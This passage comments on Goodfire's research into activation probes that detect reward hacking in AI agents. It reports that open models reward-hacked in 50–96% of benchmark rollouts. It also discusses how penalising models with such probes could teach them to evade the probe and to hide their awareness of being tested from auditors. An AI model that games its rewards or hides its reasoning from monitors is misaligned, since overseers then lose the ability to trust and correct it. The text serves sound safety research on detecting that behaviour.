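Reward hacking is the behaviour with the most at stake, and Goodfire has so far presented its probes for it as detectors, not as rewards. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) examines three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents, and reports reward hacking in 50–96% of rollouts.

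The researchers found a direction for reward hacking by subtracting average activations on one set of simple, artificial code examples from those on another. To check what it represented, they looked for internet texts that activated it strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests but not in ordinary use. This suggests the direction represents a general idea of gaming a measure, not just a pattern in code. According to Goodfire, its probes also catch cases that monitors reading the model's written reasoning miss, and work well beyond their training data.

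Goodfire proposes using the probes to pause training runs and to find tasks that are impossible or easy to cheat on, so that developers can fix them. It is still researching how such interventions could prevent models from learning to cheat. Fixing a task removes the reward for cheating, whereas a probe penalty leaves that reward in place and also rewards the policy for evading the probe. In the 2026 LeetCode experiments, penalties from a probe trained on other kinds of deception failed in most runs, so good generalisation before training would not be enough to justify using these probes as a reward.

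The labels could cause a further problem. Goodfire's examples of reward hacking include copying memorised solutions, recognising that a task is an evaluation, and reasoning about hidden tests. A model can do the last two without cheating. Using a probe trained on such labels to penalise models could teach them to hide their awareness of being tested, and auditors need to be able to see that awareness.
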